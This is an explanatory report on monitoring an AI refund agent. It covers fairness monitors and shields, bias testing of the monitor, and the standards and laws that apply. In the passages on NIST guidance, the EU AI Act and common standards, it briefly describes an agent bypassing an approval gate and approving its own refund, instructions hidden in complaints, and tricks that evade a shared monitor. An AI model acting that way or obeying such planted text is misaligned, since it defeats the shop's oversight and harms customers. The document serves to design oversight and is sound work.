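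Researchers use different measures for these situations. Demographic parity compares approval rates among all applicants, as the 12-point gap does. Equal opportunity compares them only among applicants who deserved approval, here the customers the shop owed a refund. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that studies of lending usually assume the bank learns whether an applicant would have repaid even if it refuses the loan. In practice, the bank sees repayment only on loans it grants, a problem called selective labels. The shop has the same problem, so it would have to re-examine a sample of refused requests to estimate how many it should have granted.

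### Monitors that update after every decision

A monthly count may find a problem weeks after it starts. A runtime fairness monitor instead updates its estimate as decisions arrive. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, designed monitors that need only the sequence of decisions and no access to the model that makes them. For the refund gap, the method amounts to this:

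1. Match each request from group A with one from group B.
2. Score the pair 1 if the agent granted only group A's request, −1 if it granted only group B's, and 0 otherwise.
3. Update the average score *R* after pair number *t*, using *R*ₜ = ((*t* − 1) × *R*ₜ₋₁ + new score) / *t*.
4. Report an interval around the average, which narrows as *t* grows.

With an error probability δ, one version of the interval is

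*R*ₜ ± √(2 ln(2/δ) / *t*).

After 1,000 pairs, a 95 per cent interval is 12 ± 8.6 points, or about 3 to 21. It is wider than the earlier interval because it is valid for any approval rates and any number of pairs, while the usual formula is an approximation for large samples.

This interval has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value at any one moment, a property Henzinger and colleagues call pointwise soundness. Over an unlimited run, it will almost certainly miss the true value at some point. If the shop sounds an alarm the first time the interval excludes zero, it will eventually raise a false alarm even when the agent treats both groups alike. A uniformly sound interval instead has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value throughout the run.

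That stronger guarantee requires a much wider interval. Henzinger and colleagues' formula gives a uniform interval of 12 ± 19 points after 1,000 pairs, which is no more informative than the usual interval from 50 requests per group. If the gap stayed at 12 points, the uniform interval would exclude zero only after about 2,550 requests from each group. The shop should use the uniform interval for an alarm that can go off at any time, but the usual interval is enough for a report on a date fixed in advance.

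The monitors took less than a millisecond per update in simulations of bank loans and college admissions. It is harder to account for an agent whose behaviour may change. *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of two coins, one landing heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. If someone tosses one coin for a long time before switching to the other, a monitor that assumes a fixed rate will report a lasting bias with high confidence, although heads and tails balance in the long run. A refund agent that favoured group A during one sale and group B during the next could cause the same error.

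Another version of the monitor allows for such changes, but engineers have to supply an upper limit, τ, on the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps after which the starting conditions no longer matter. For a simple approval rate, the published formulas make the interval 3√τ times as wide, so with a limit of 10 steps the monitor would need 90 times as many decisions for the same precision. Without any assumptions, no monitor can estimate an agent's long-run approval rate, because the agent could start behaving differently tomorrow. The monitor can still report exactly what happened in the past. The shop should at least start a new estimate whenever the supplier changes the model.

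### Shields that change decisions

A fairness shield changes some decisions to keep the gap within a limit, whereas a fairness monitor can only raise a warning. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) presents a shield for decisions with two outcomes, such as granting or refusing a refund. For each customer, the shield receives the customer's group, the agent's recommendation and the penalty for overruling it, then makes the final decision.

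The shield works backwards from a fixed number of decisions, called the horizon. Let *v* be the lowest expected cost of staying fair from a given state onwards. At the horizon, *v* is 0 if the gap is within the limit and infinite if it isn't. For earlier states,

*v*(state) = Σ θ(*x*) × min{*v*(state after agreeing), *v*(state after overruling) + *c*},

where θ(*x*) is the probability that the next case is *x*, the sum covers all possible cases, and *c* is the cost of overruling the agent.

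Suppose the limit is 10 points over 100 requests and every change costs 1. After 99 requests, the agent has granted 24 of 50 in group A and 19 of 49 in group B. Only one of the four possible last cases requires a change:

| Last customer | Agent recommends | Gap if the shield agrees | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Grant | 10.2 points | Refuse |
| Group A | Refuse | 8.3 points | Refuse |
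| Group B | Grant | 8.0 points | Grant |
| Group B | Refuse | 10.0 points | Refuse |

If half of all requests come from group A and the agent recommends granting 48 per cent of those, the expected cost of this state is 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.24.

One request earlier, the agent has granted 24 of 50 refunds in group A and 18 of 48 in group B, and it proposes to refuse another customer from group B. Refusing would bring group B to 18 of 49. If the last customer then came from group A, the gap would exceed 10 points whether or not she got a refund, so refusing has an infinite cost. The shield therefore grants the refund, at an expected total cost of 1.24.

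For demographic parity, the shield needs only four counts, the requests and approvals in each group, rather than the whole history. The number of states therefore grows with the fourth power of the horizon instead of exponentially. Cano and colleagues computed a shield for 100 decisions in about one second.

They tested shields on four public datasets about income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending, with limits between 5 and 20 points. Without a shield, the models exceeded the limit for demographic parity in 44 per cent of cases and for equal opportunity in 65 per cent. With a shield, they never exceeded either limit at the horizon. The algorithm guarantees this result, so the tests are more informative about the loss of accuracy. On a German credit dataset, with a 10-point limit and groups defined by gender, enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy by between 0.3 and 1.4 per cent,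 depending on how the model had been trained. Enforcing equal opportunity reduced it by 52 to 54 per cent. Whether a shield is feasible therefore depends heavily on which measure it enforces.

A strict limit can also force absurd decisions. If the limit is below 1 percentage point over 100 requests and the first 99 all come from group A, the shield must have granted all of them or refused all of them, because otherwise a single customer from group B would push the gap over the limit. Such extreme sequences are rare when both groups are large, but a shop with few customers in one group will see milder cases.

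An agent's decisions can be fair within each month but unfair over a longer period. Suppose one group A customer and 99 group B customers ask for refunds in January, and the agent refuses them all. In February, 99 group A customers and one group B customer ask, and it grants every request. The gap between the groups' approval rates is zero in each month but 98 percentage points over both. *Fairness Shields* therefore compares a shield that starts afresh each period with one recalculated from past decisions. Over ten periods, the first kept demographic parity within the limit in about 96 per cent of runs, and the recalculated one did so in all of them.

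### How many decisions change

These shields do nothing until the limit is at risk of being exceeded, and then take full control of a decision. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, propose a gentler design. An energy shield can reverse only decisions that would widen the gap, and it is more likely to do so when the gap is larger. They compared it with the two earlier kinds on income, credit and reoffending data. All three had a limit of 15 points, and the energy shield also had a long-run target of at most 7.5 points.

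| Shield | Average gap after 500 decisions | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Energy shield | 2.6 points | 24.7 (4.9%) |
| Same shield reused each period | 3.6 points | 23.5 (4.7%) |
| Shield recalculated each period | 7.2 points | 5.9 (1.2%) |

The energy shield achieved the smallest gap, but it changed about four times as many decisions as the recalculated shield, which was also well within its required limit. If a 15-point gap is really acceptable, the recalculated shield is preferable because it intervenes less.

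For a steady agent, Cano and colleagues prove that the share of decisions an energy shield changes in the long run is smaller than the reduction in the gap. Reducing the refund gap from 12 to 5 points would therefore change fewer than 7 per cent of decisions. The shield would settle at a reversal probability of

(0.12 − 0.05) / (1 + 0.12) = 0.0625.

For every 1,000 requests from each group, it would turn 30 of the agent's 480 approvals in group A into refusals and 40 of the 640 refusals in group B into approvals. The approval rates would then be 45 per cent for group A and 40 per cent for group B, and only 70 of the 2,000 decisions, or 3.5 per cent, would change.

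The 30 customers in group A would lose a refund because of their group and a random draw, even if the shop owed them the money. The shop could avoid this by changing only refusals. Granting 70 more requests in group B would raise that group's approval rate to 43 per cent, leaving the same 5-point gap with the same number of changes. This would cost the shop more, and some of the 70 might have no valid claim. *Fairness Shields* allows a different penalty for each change, which could make the shield more likely to change borderline cases, but its tests used the same penalty for every change.

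A shield also leaves the cause of the gap in place. If the agent waives receipts only for group A, the shop should correct that practice and use a shield, if at all, only until the correction works. Cano and colleagues also suggest using a shield where people make the final decisions, to adjust recommendations before a human expert receives them. The shop's managers could then reject a change that makes no sense for a particular customer. But the gap would no longer have a guaranteed limit, and managers would have to know which recommendations the shield had altered.

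### Testing the monitor itself

The monitor that holds suspicious refunds can discriminate too, so the shop should calculate its error rates separately for each group. Suppose employees examine 500 permitted refunds in each group and find that the monitor wrongly held 10 in group A and 25 in group B. The false positive rates are 2 and 5 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 3-point difference is about 0.7 to 5.3 points. This is good evidence that honest customers in group B face more delays than those in group A.

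True positive rates are harder to compare because violations are rare. If the same checks find only ten violations in each group, and the monitor caught nine in group A and seven in group B, the rates are 90 and 70 per cent, but the interval for the difference is roughly −14 to 54 points. The shop can narrow the interval by planting test violations in the monitor's input. With 200 per group and the same rates, it would be 12 to 28 points. The shop needs both kinds of rate, as the hate speech results for Hindi showed.

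#### Paired cases

A paired test gives the monitor two versions of a case that differ in one attribute, such as the customer's name or language. This removes differences in the claims themselves, such as how late they were. Suppose the shop tests 400 pairs of permitted refunds, changing only the name:

| | Group B version held | Group B version allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A version held** | 34 | 6 |
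| **Group A version allowed** | 24 | 336 |

Only the 30 pairs with different verdicts provide information about the effect of the name. If the name made no difference, the monitor would be equally likely to hold either version in each of those pairs. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would then happen by chance about once in 700 tests. The monitor held 58 group B versions and 40 group A versions, a difference of 4.5 percentage points. If these counts came from two unrelated sets of 400 refunds, the interval for the difference would just include zero. Pairing can therefore detect differences that would remain uncertain with separate samples of the same size.

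Judge models sometimes give different verdicts on identical cases, so the shop should also run identical pairs. The test also has to present actions in the format the monitor receives in daily use, because of self-attribution bias. A name may suggest age or social class as well as ethnicity, so the shop should try many names for each group.

Paired tests can't find every kind of bias. Changing the name wouldn't expose the bias in the fraud rule about unusual addresses, for example, but comparing error rates in real cases would.

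#### Random audits

Real cases give reliable error rates only if the shop chooses them properly. Past alarms are a poor basis because some refunds are checked more than others. A random audit avoids this problem by selecting refunds by lot, regardless of what the monitor decided or how many alarms a group has produced.

The shop could randomly select the same number of cases from each group, including refused requests, refunds the monitor allowed and refunds it held. The employees who examine them shouldn't know the monitor's verdict. If group B is small, the shop will check a larger share of its cases and has to correct for that when it estimates the overall violation rate.

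To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between violation rates of 2 and 4 per cent, the shop would need to audit about 1,140 cases per group. At three minutes a case, auditing both groups would take 114 hours. If the shop already makes 4,000 checks a month, it could reserve 1,000 of them for random cases and finish the audit in less than three months. It could use the other 3,000 to check refunds that look risky, as long as it doesn't use those results to compare the groups.

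### Fairness measures that conflict

Good data doesn't settle what counts as fair. Suppose a random audit finds that 10 per cent of refund requests in group A are fraudulent and 20 per cent in group B, and that the monitor catches 80 per cent of frauds in both. The shop might want alarms to be equally reliable in both groups, or it might want honest customers to face the same risk of a wrongful hold. It can't have both:

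| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent requests | 100 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Frauds held | 80 | 160 |
| **If half of all alarms are right in each group** | | |
| Honest requests held | 80 of 900 (8.9%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| **If the false positive rate is 10 per cent in each group** | | |
| Honest requests held | 90 of 900 | 80 of 800 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 47% | 67% |

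With a true positive rate TPR, a violation rate *p* and a share *s* of alarms that are right, the false positive rate has to be

FPR = TPR × (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × ((1 − *s*) / *s*).

If two groups have the same TPR and *s* but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must differ unless the monitor catches nothing or never raises a false alarm. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that several fairness criteria conflict in this way for tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Unequal error rates in such a tool can burden one group more than another.

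Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated in each group. For example, 30 per cent of the actions with a score of 0.3 are violations.
- Permitted actions have the same average score, *x*, in both groups.
- Violations have the same average score, *y*, in both groups.

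Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to its number of violations. Dividing by the number of actions gives

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or *x*(1 − *p*)/*p* = 1 − *y*.

The right-hand side is the same for both groups. If their violation rates differ, the left-hand side can be the same only if *x* is 0, and then *y* must be 1. The monitor would have to score every permitted action 0 and every violation 1. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the monitor is perfect or the groups have the same violation rate.

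For holding refunds, equal false positive rates are probably the better choice, because a wrongful hold harms an honest customer. Managers would then need to know that alarms about group A are correct less often. Before accepting this trade-off, the shop should check that the difference in violation rates was measured with random audits and isn't a result of uneven checking.

### The need for sensitive data

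All the comparisons between real customers require knowing which group each customer belongs to. The shop already has the language of each complaint and the delivery address. It probably doesn't know customers' ethnicity or disabilities, and many would reasonably object to sharing this information to get a refund for a coffee machine.

Paired tests avoid the problem because the shop can invent the customers. For real customers, the shop could run a voluntary survey and store the answers separately from its order records. People who distrust the shop may be less likely to answer, and they may also be the people it treats worst.

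Guessing a customer's group from her name requires no survey, but it creates sensitive data without her consent and hides part of the gap in approval rates. Suppose the true rates are 48 and 36 per cent, a fifth of the people in each guessed group belong to the other one, and these errors are unrelated to refund decisions. The measured rates would then be 45.6 and 38.4 per cent, so the 12-point gap would appear to be 7.2 points.

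The shop can also limit what it stores. A monitor for demographic parity needs only the four counts, so the software could add each decision to the right count and then delete the record of the customer's group. The shop could then detect a gap but not investigate it, because comparing late requests with punctual ones requires more detail. A separate team could hold that detail for a random sample of cases and give managers only the totals. This separation isn't possible with a fairness shield, because the shield needs each customer's group at the moment it decides on her refund.

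## Standards and legal duties

Under current standards and law, the shop can largely decide for itself how closely to monitor its refund agent and whether to test the monitor for bias. As of late 2026, nearly all the guidance written specifically for agents is voluntary, and the EU's main rules on logging and human oversight don't apply until December 2027. But data protection law already limits what the monitor may record.

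### NIST's study of monitoring

Rao and colleagues wanted to know how organisations monitor AI systems after release and what makes this difficult. In April and May 2025, NIST held one workshop for federal agencies, one for invited outside experts and a larger one for members of its AI consortium. Its staff also collected 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted comments from the workshops and passages from the papers into six kinds of monitoring. The last column of the table shows how each kind applies to the refund agent.

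| Kind of monitoring | Question | What the shop could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of complaints the agent resolves correctly |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Failed tool calls and delays |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Whether customers understand the replies |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Instructions hidden in complaints |
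| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and internal controls? | Breaches of the three norms |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether wrongful refusals fall mainly on one group |

NIST counts any measurement after release as monitoring, so a yearly customer survey qualifies. A runtime monitor that checks the shop's norms mostly does compliance monitoring, which received relatively little attention in both the workshops and the papers. Participants mainly had trouble deciding what to monitor, not how to monitor it. The shop had the same trouble with its 24-hour norm, because the managers had to decide what counts as an answer before they could time one, and the timing itself was easy.

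Bias comes up under large-scale impacts, where a participant asked how to tell whether some groups suffer more harm than others. A product that a company buys for "compliance monitoring" may not compare customers by group.

The study's main finding for the shop is that trusted monitoring methods are missing. One participant complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Others didn't know what to measure, whether anyone had assessed the available tools, or what to do when a tool found something unusual. Organisations often have no correct answers to compare a system's outputs with. One participant said people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results altogether.

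These are the views of people who attended, so they don't show how common each problem is. NIST reports that over 250 people attended in total, but its figures for the three workshops add up to 216. The papers date from before July 2025, so the study doesn't cover the 2026 tests of agent monitors. It recommends no particular method and imposes no duties.

### American guidance on agents

NIST started a separate programme for agents in February 2026. Its announcement, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, describes three lines of work: helping industry develop standards, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agents' security and identity. The announcement sets no requirements for monitors. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST also asked the public for advice on securing agents, including on monitoring, logging and responding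 to incidents.

The identity work has since produced a set of principles. With three co-authors, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published ten of them on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises what they ask for:

- Each agent has its own identity, which leads back to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
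- What it is permitted to do stays separate from what it decides to try.
- People take part when the stakes are high.
- A record that the agent can't alter shows what it did, and any tampering is evident.

The first principle matters for the refund norm. If the shop let the agent log in with a manager's account, the approval system would attribute the agent's actions to the manager. The agent could then approve its own refund of 340 euros, and the monitor would find a valid approval on record. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle. The project is due to end with a detailed practice guide, but for now the shop has only a list of aims to work from.

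On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which lists ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that act outside their instructions. (A September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to organisations that deploy them. They include watching for unexpected activity, making sure that monitors work and are secure, keeping evidence, and notifying the government.

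The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that undermine its operator's rules or controls. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but didn't become one. Their examples include unauthorised financial transactions. If the refund agent bypassed the gate and paid a large refund on its own initiative, that could be a control incident. If it paid because an attacker had hidden an instruction in the complaint, the agencies would count the action as instructed. The tool call might be identical in both cases, so the shop could tell them apart only if its trace included what the agent had read, as well as the amounts and approvals that would be enough to enforce the refund limit.

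Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that NIST's advice leaves victims dangerously exposed. NIST's ten practices include coordinating with affected parties, but they are voluntary, so an organisation whose systems an agent has entered can't use them to demand the agent's trace.

NIST plans to revise its general guide to incident response and may update its guide to managing logs, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants at the workshop behind these plans warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can react, which is a reason to write down in advance which alarms stop an agent automatically, as the October practices also recommend.

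### ISO, European and Singapore guidance

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires the organisation to assess risks, evaluate its performance, carry out internal audits and correct problems. An annex lists controls that the organisation must adopt or justify leaving out, including monitoring AI systems in operation and recording event logs. An outside body can certify compliance. The standard binds only organisations that choose to follow it or agree to do so in a contract.

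Customers can learn little from a certificate about how well a particular monitor works. The shop could obtain one with a monitor that misses 30 per cent of violations, provided it had measured the problem, accepted the risk and planned improvements. The shop would still be better off than if it had never measured the figure.

More specific standards are less settled. ISO and its sister organisation IEC have been drafting a standard on logging by AI systems and guidance on human oversight. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing standards for the EU's AI Act, including one on logging, transparency and oversight. Companies don't have to follow these European standards, but once the EU formally recognises one, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal duties it covers. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) reported in May, in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready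 for Agents*, that the European standards were unfinished and delayed to late 2026. They want the standards committees to address agents explicitly.

Singapore published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026, which is also voluntary. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's powers and access in advance, define the points at which a person must approve an action, monitor the agent after release, and inform its users. It also gives automation bias as a reason to check whether human approval still works.

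| Document | What it asks of monitoring | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-4 (Rao and colleagues) | Nothing; it describes practices and problems | No |
| NIST's ten identity principles | Link actions to an agent's identity and keep records it can't alter | No |
| The three agencies' ten practices | Watch for unexpected activity, and test and protect the monitors | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Monitor systems in use and keep event logs as part of a managed process | Only by choice or contract |
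| Singapore's framework | Monitor agents after release and check that human approval works | No |

Voluntary documents can become hard to ignore. Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and what buyers put in contracts. If the shop's bank asked for a log that the agent can't alter, the shop would in effect have to follow the principle.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law, but it has no special rules for agents. The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that agents aren't a separate category and that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are enough to cover them. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

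Most of the EU AI Act's duties relevant to monitoring apply only to high-risk systems. The Act lists high-risk uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Handling refunds for an online shop isn't on the list, but since 2 August 2026 the shop must make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system.

The agent would probably become high-risk if it also assessed whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. The monitor could become high-risk even if the agent didn't, because the trace shows how quickly each manager approves refunds, and the list of high-risk uses includes using AI to monitor and evaluate workers' performance.

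The EU has postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. The table lists the main duties that concern monitoring. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

| Duty | Provider | Deployer |
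|---|---|---|
| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Build in automatic logging and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Monitoring in use (Article 26) | Supply the instructions for use | Follow the instructions, report risks and suspend use if necessary |
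| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | Pass relevant information to the provider |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Report to the authorities, usually within 15 days of becoming aware | Inform the provider and the authorities immediately |

The reporting deadline falls to 10 days after a death and two days after serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Fines for breaking these duties can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

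Article 12 requires logs only of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. None of these articles explicitly requires a monitor that checks each action before it takes effect, but a provider might need one to reduce risks sufficiently, for example if an agent can take harmful actions that nobody can undo.

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak remedy. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers missed most of the hidden defects despite a warning about the automatic checks. But the article also requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and an authority could reasonably ask for evidence of this, such as how many planted violations reviewers catch.

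Reporting deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of an incident give it a reason not to look for incidents. In the Medicare case, a 15-day deadline of this kind would have applied only to the 29 days after OpenAI had documented the breach, not to the 54 days before. The same incentive applies to bias. A serious incident can include a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, which could cover discrimination, but a company that never compares results across groups is less likely to become aware of it. The duty to actively collect performance data should weaken this incentive if authorities enforce it.

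The companies that make the underlying models have separate duties. The European Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in classifying it as a systemic risk. Providers of models classified this way must manage that risk. Their duty may make the shop's agent safer, but it doesn't specify what the shop should monitor.

#### Does the Act fit agents?

Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. Their criticism of its oversight rules is partly right. Article 14 requires a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. But if an agent has already emailed a customer's record to a stranger, stopping it cannot restore a safe state. The article would fit agents better if it distinguished stopping an agent from preventing an irreversible action.

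They also say that the Act treats oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, when controlling agents requires technical means such as anomaly detection and automatic logging. This claim is too strong, because Article 12 makes automatic logging compulsory and Article 14 requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies. Article 14 also requires oversight to suit the system's level of autonomy, so an authority could expect closer oversight of an agent that moves money than of one that suggests a reply.

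Hidden instructions are another of their examples, because the list of attacks in Article 15 of the Act doesn't mention them. The list does include inputs designed to make a model err, which seems to cover an instruction planted in a complaint. A standard that named hidden instructions would remove the doubt.

Their main point about fairness holds, because the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment leaves out most private employers and doesn't require continuous measurement. Other articles fill part of the gap. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This feedback resembles the loop in which alarms in a region lead to more checks there, although Article 15 wouldn't cover a manager who divides the checks among regions by hand.

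They criticize the Act's data rules on privacy grounds for assuming a fixed dataset collected before release, when an agent keeps collecting data as it works. This describes the Act fairly, but general data protection law covers what an agent collects in use. They are also right that accuracy is hard to define when a task has no single correct result. There may be no definite answer to whether the agent offered "reasonable compensation", as there is to whether it exceeded the 200-euro limit.

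The Act's text is more adaptable than Gardhouse and Oueslati suggest, but adaptable wording leaves companies unsure what the Act requires. Gardhouse and Oueslati mostly propose standards and official guidance, which could settle many of these questions without a new law.

### British and other American measures

On 8 October 2026, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened a six-week call for evidence on the data protection risks of AI agents. The ICO also confirmed that it had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and uses of agents, and said that an agent's autonomy doesn't excuse poor compliance.

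According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO also currently expects organisations to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and to set approval thresholds that match the risk of what it can do with personal data. The ICO suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. The shop's refund limit is an approval threshold, but it is based on the amount of money. The email norm is closer to the ICO's concern with personal data.

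On 30 October, the ICO and the regulators for competition, finance and communications issued a joint statement on personal agents. The statement explains how existing law applies to these agents, according to *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the announcement by the regulators' cooperation forum, the DRCF. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) says businesses should consider how consumers will know when an agent is acting for them, how they give it permission and who is responsible for mistakes.

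| | ICO, 8 October | Four regulators, 30 October |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Any agent that handles personal data | Personal agents acting for consumers |
| Question for the shop | What may our refund agent do with customers' data? | How do we deal with an agent that a customer sends us? |
| Legal effect | Existing law applies; evidence for later guidance | Existing law applies; regulators coordinate their work |

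The joint statement points to a problem that the shop's norms don't cover. A customer's own agent might complain about the coffee machine and ask for the refund to go to a new account. The shop's monitor would need to establish whether the customer had authorised that. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the UK financial regulator, the FCA, already tells firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, what it may do and what its owner has consented to.

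Consumers seem to have similar doubts about giving agents such powers. In one survey that Lewis Silkin cites, 66 per cent trusted AI to compare prices but only 11 per cent trusted it to place an order. Some respondents to the regulators' wider study of AI and consumers called for traceable logs of what agents do.

In November, the regulators followed up with a letter to ministers setting out what they expect of firms that launch personal agents (DRCF, 2026). According to Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), firms should contact regulators early, meet the legal requirements before launch and assess later changes against them. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting arrangement with the ICO when it launched its agent Muse in the UK. The article also gives an example similar to the refund agent, in which a retailer may be happy for an agent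 to check an order's status but want a separate assessment of a feature that requests refunds. Separate assessment is sensible because a monitor tested on the old feature may not work on the new one.

Malcolm (2026), writing for the ICO in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, says the regulator's guidance on agents is due in spring 2027. The ICO is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

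Financial firms face stricter expectations. They remain responsible for AI systems from suppliers, and they must show that they understand the real-time controls these systems need. The FCA has also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

Near-miss reports need a careful definition because a gate that blocks a payment may have prevented an incident or made an error. When violations are rare, most alarms are false, so a bank that reported all of them would swamp the regulator with false alarms. If it reported only confirmed violations, someone would have to review each alarm first. A bank could report serious confirmed cases individually and give the rest as totals, along with the number of alarms reviewed.

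In the United States, the recent federal measures on agents are largely voluntary, including the ten practices and the White House accord with AI companies. Illinois has an audit law that doesn't depend on a company's willingness to take part.

### How data protection law limits monitoring

A monitor also processes personal data, so it should record only what its purpose requires. The UK's data protection law requires personal information to be "adequate, relevant, and limited to what is necessary", as NAVEX quotes it, and EU law has the same principle. Recording the few facts that the shop's norms depend on should meet this test, but keeping every complaint in full in case it proves useful probably wouldn't.

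Lewis Silkin (2026) summarises an earlier paper in which the British regulators call for agents to produce auditable records and to receive data only as they need it, as employees do. These two requirements are in some tension. The limit on data should also apply to the monitor. For example, a judge model that reads complaints shouldn't receive payment details it doesn't use.

The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise. The refund agent isn't a high-risk system, so the shop has to choose and justify its own retention period, which can be longer for amounts and approvals than for full messages.

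Pratt and Tanjaya, cited by Rao and colleagues, point out that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Removing names may not be enough. A record of a 340-euro refund at 09:41 for a broken coffee machine could still identify the customer to anyone who knows her. An auditor could instead examine the logs on the company's premises and take away only the error rates.

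Testing for bias may also require sensitive data. Ethnicity and health have special protection under data protection law, while the language of a complaint usually doesn't. The AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use specially protected data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

EU law also limits what a monitor may decide alone, generally restricting fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Holding a 15-euro refund for an hour probably has no such effect, but closing a customer's account for suspected fraud might. Human involvement has to be real, so adding a manager who approves whatever the monitor recommends wouldn't be enough. The shop could check whether managers are really involved by counting how often they overrule the monitor when it is wrong.

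Data protection law can also be a reason to monitor agents. National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* points out that an organisation may not know in advance what personal data its agent will collect or pass on. If a customer asks who has received her address, the shop may need the agent's trace to answer. The law therefore favours short, well-chosen records over a complete archive or no record.

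### The case for common standards

Common definitions would make monitors easier to compare. Suppose one supplier says its monitor wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of permitted actions, and another says its monitor interferes with 33 per cent of compliant tasks. If each task has 100 steps and errors are independent, both figures describe the same error rate, although the second sounds far worse. Buyers can't compare the monitors unless both suppliers count the same thing and test on similar work.

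A common log format would help outside auditors too. When an agent passes work to another company's agent, each company may hold half of the trace. If both record the time, the agent's identity, the action, the monitor's verdict and any approval in the same way, an auditor can combine the halves. Otherwise, she may spend most of her time working out whether two entries refer to the same action.

Standards can also lead to box-ticking. An auditor can easily confirm that a log exists, that a manager has a stop button, and that someone approves large refunds. It is harder to check whether the log is complete and whether the manager reads what she approves. Participants in NIST's workshops mentioned two related problems. One is Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. For example, a shop judged by how few alarms it raises could improve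 its score by making its monitor less sensitive. The other is the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data is easy to find.

Requiring results as well as procedures would reduce this risk. A standard could require the shop to report what share of planted violations its human reviewer rejects, not just whether a person approves large refunds. It could also require the false positive rate for each language the shop serves, with an uncertainty interval. These figures cost more to produce, so the requirement should apply mainly to agents that can do serious harm.

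#### One monitor for everyone

If a standard leads every company to buy the same monitor, they will all share its errors. Suppose 50 companies run similar agents, and any monitor has a 10 per cent chance of missing a particular new trick. If the companies use different monitors with independent errors, the trick will work at five of them on average, and it will almost certainly work at one or more. If they all use the same monitor, the trick has a 10 per cent chance of working at all 50 and will otherwise work at none.

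The average loss is the same, but simultaneous losses are much harder to recover from. A single shop can absorb some fraudulent refunds, whereas losses at 50 shops at once could overwhelm the payment companies and insurers they share. However, a shared monitor can be corrected once to protect every shop, without having to correct a separate monitor at each.

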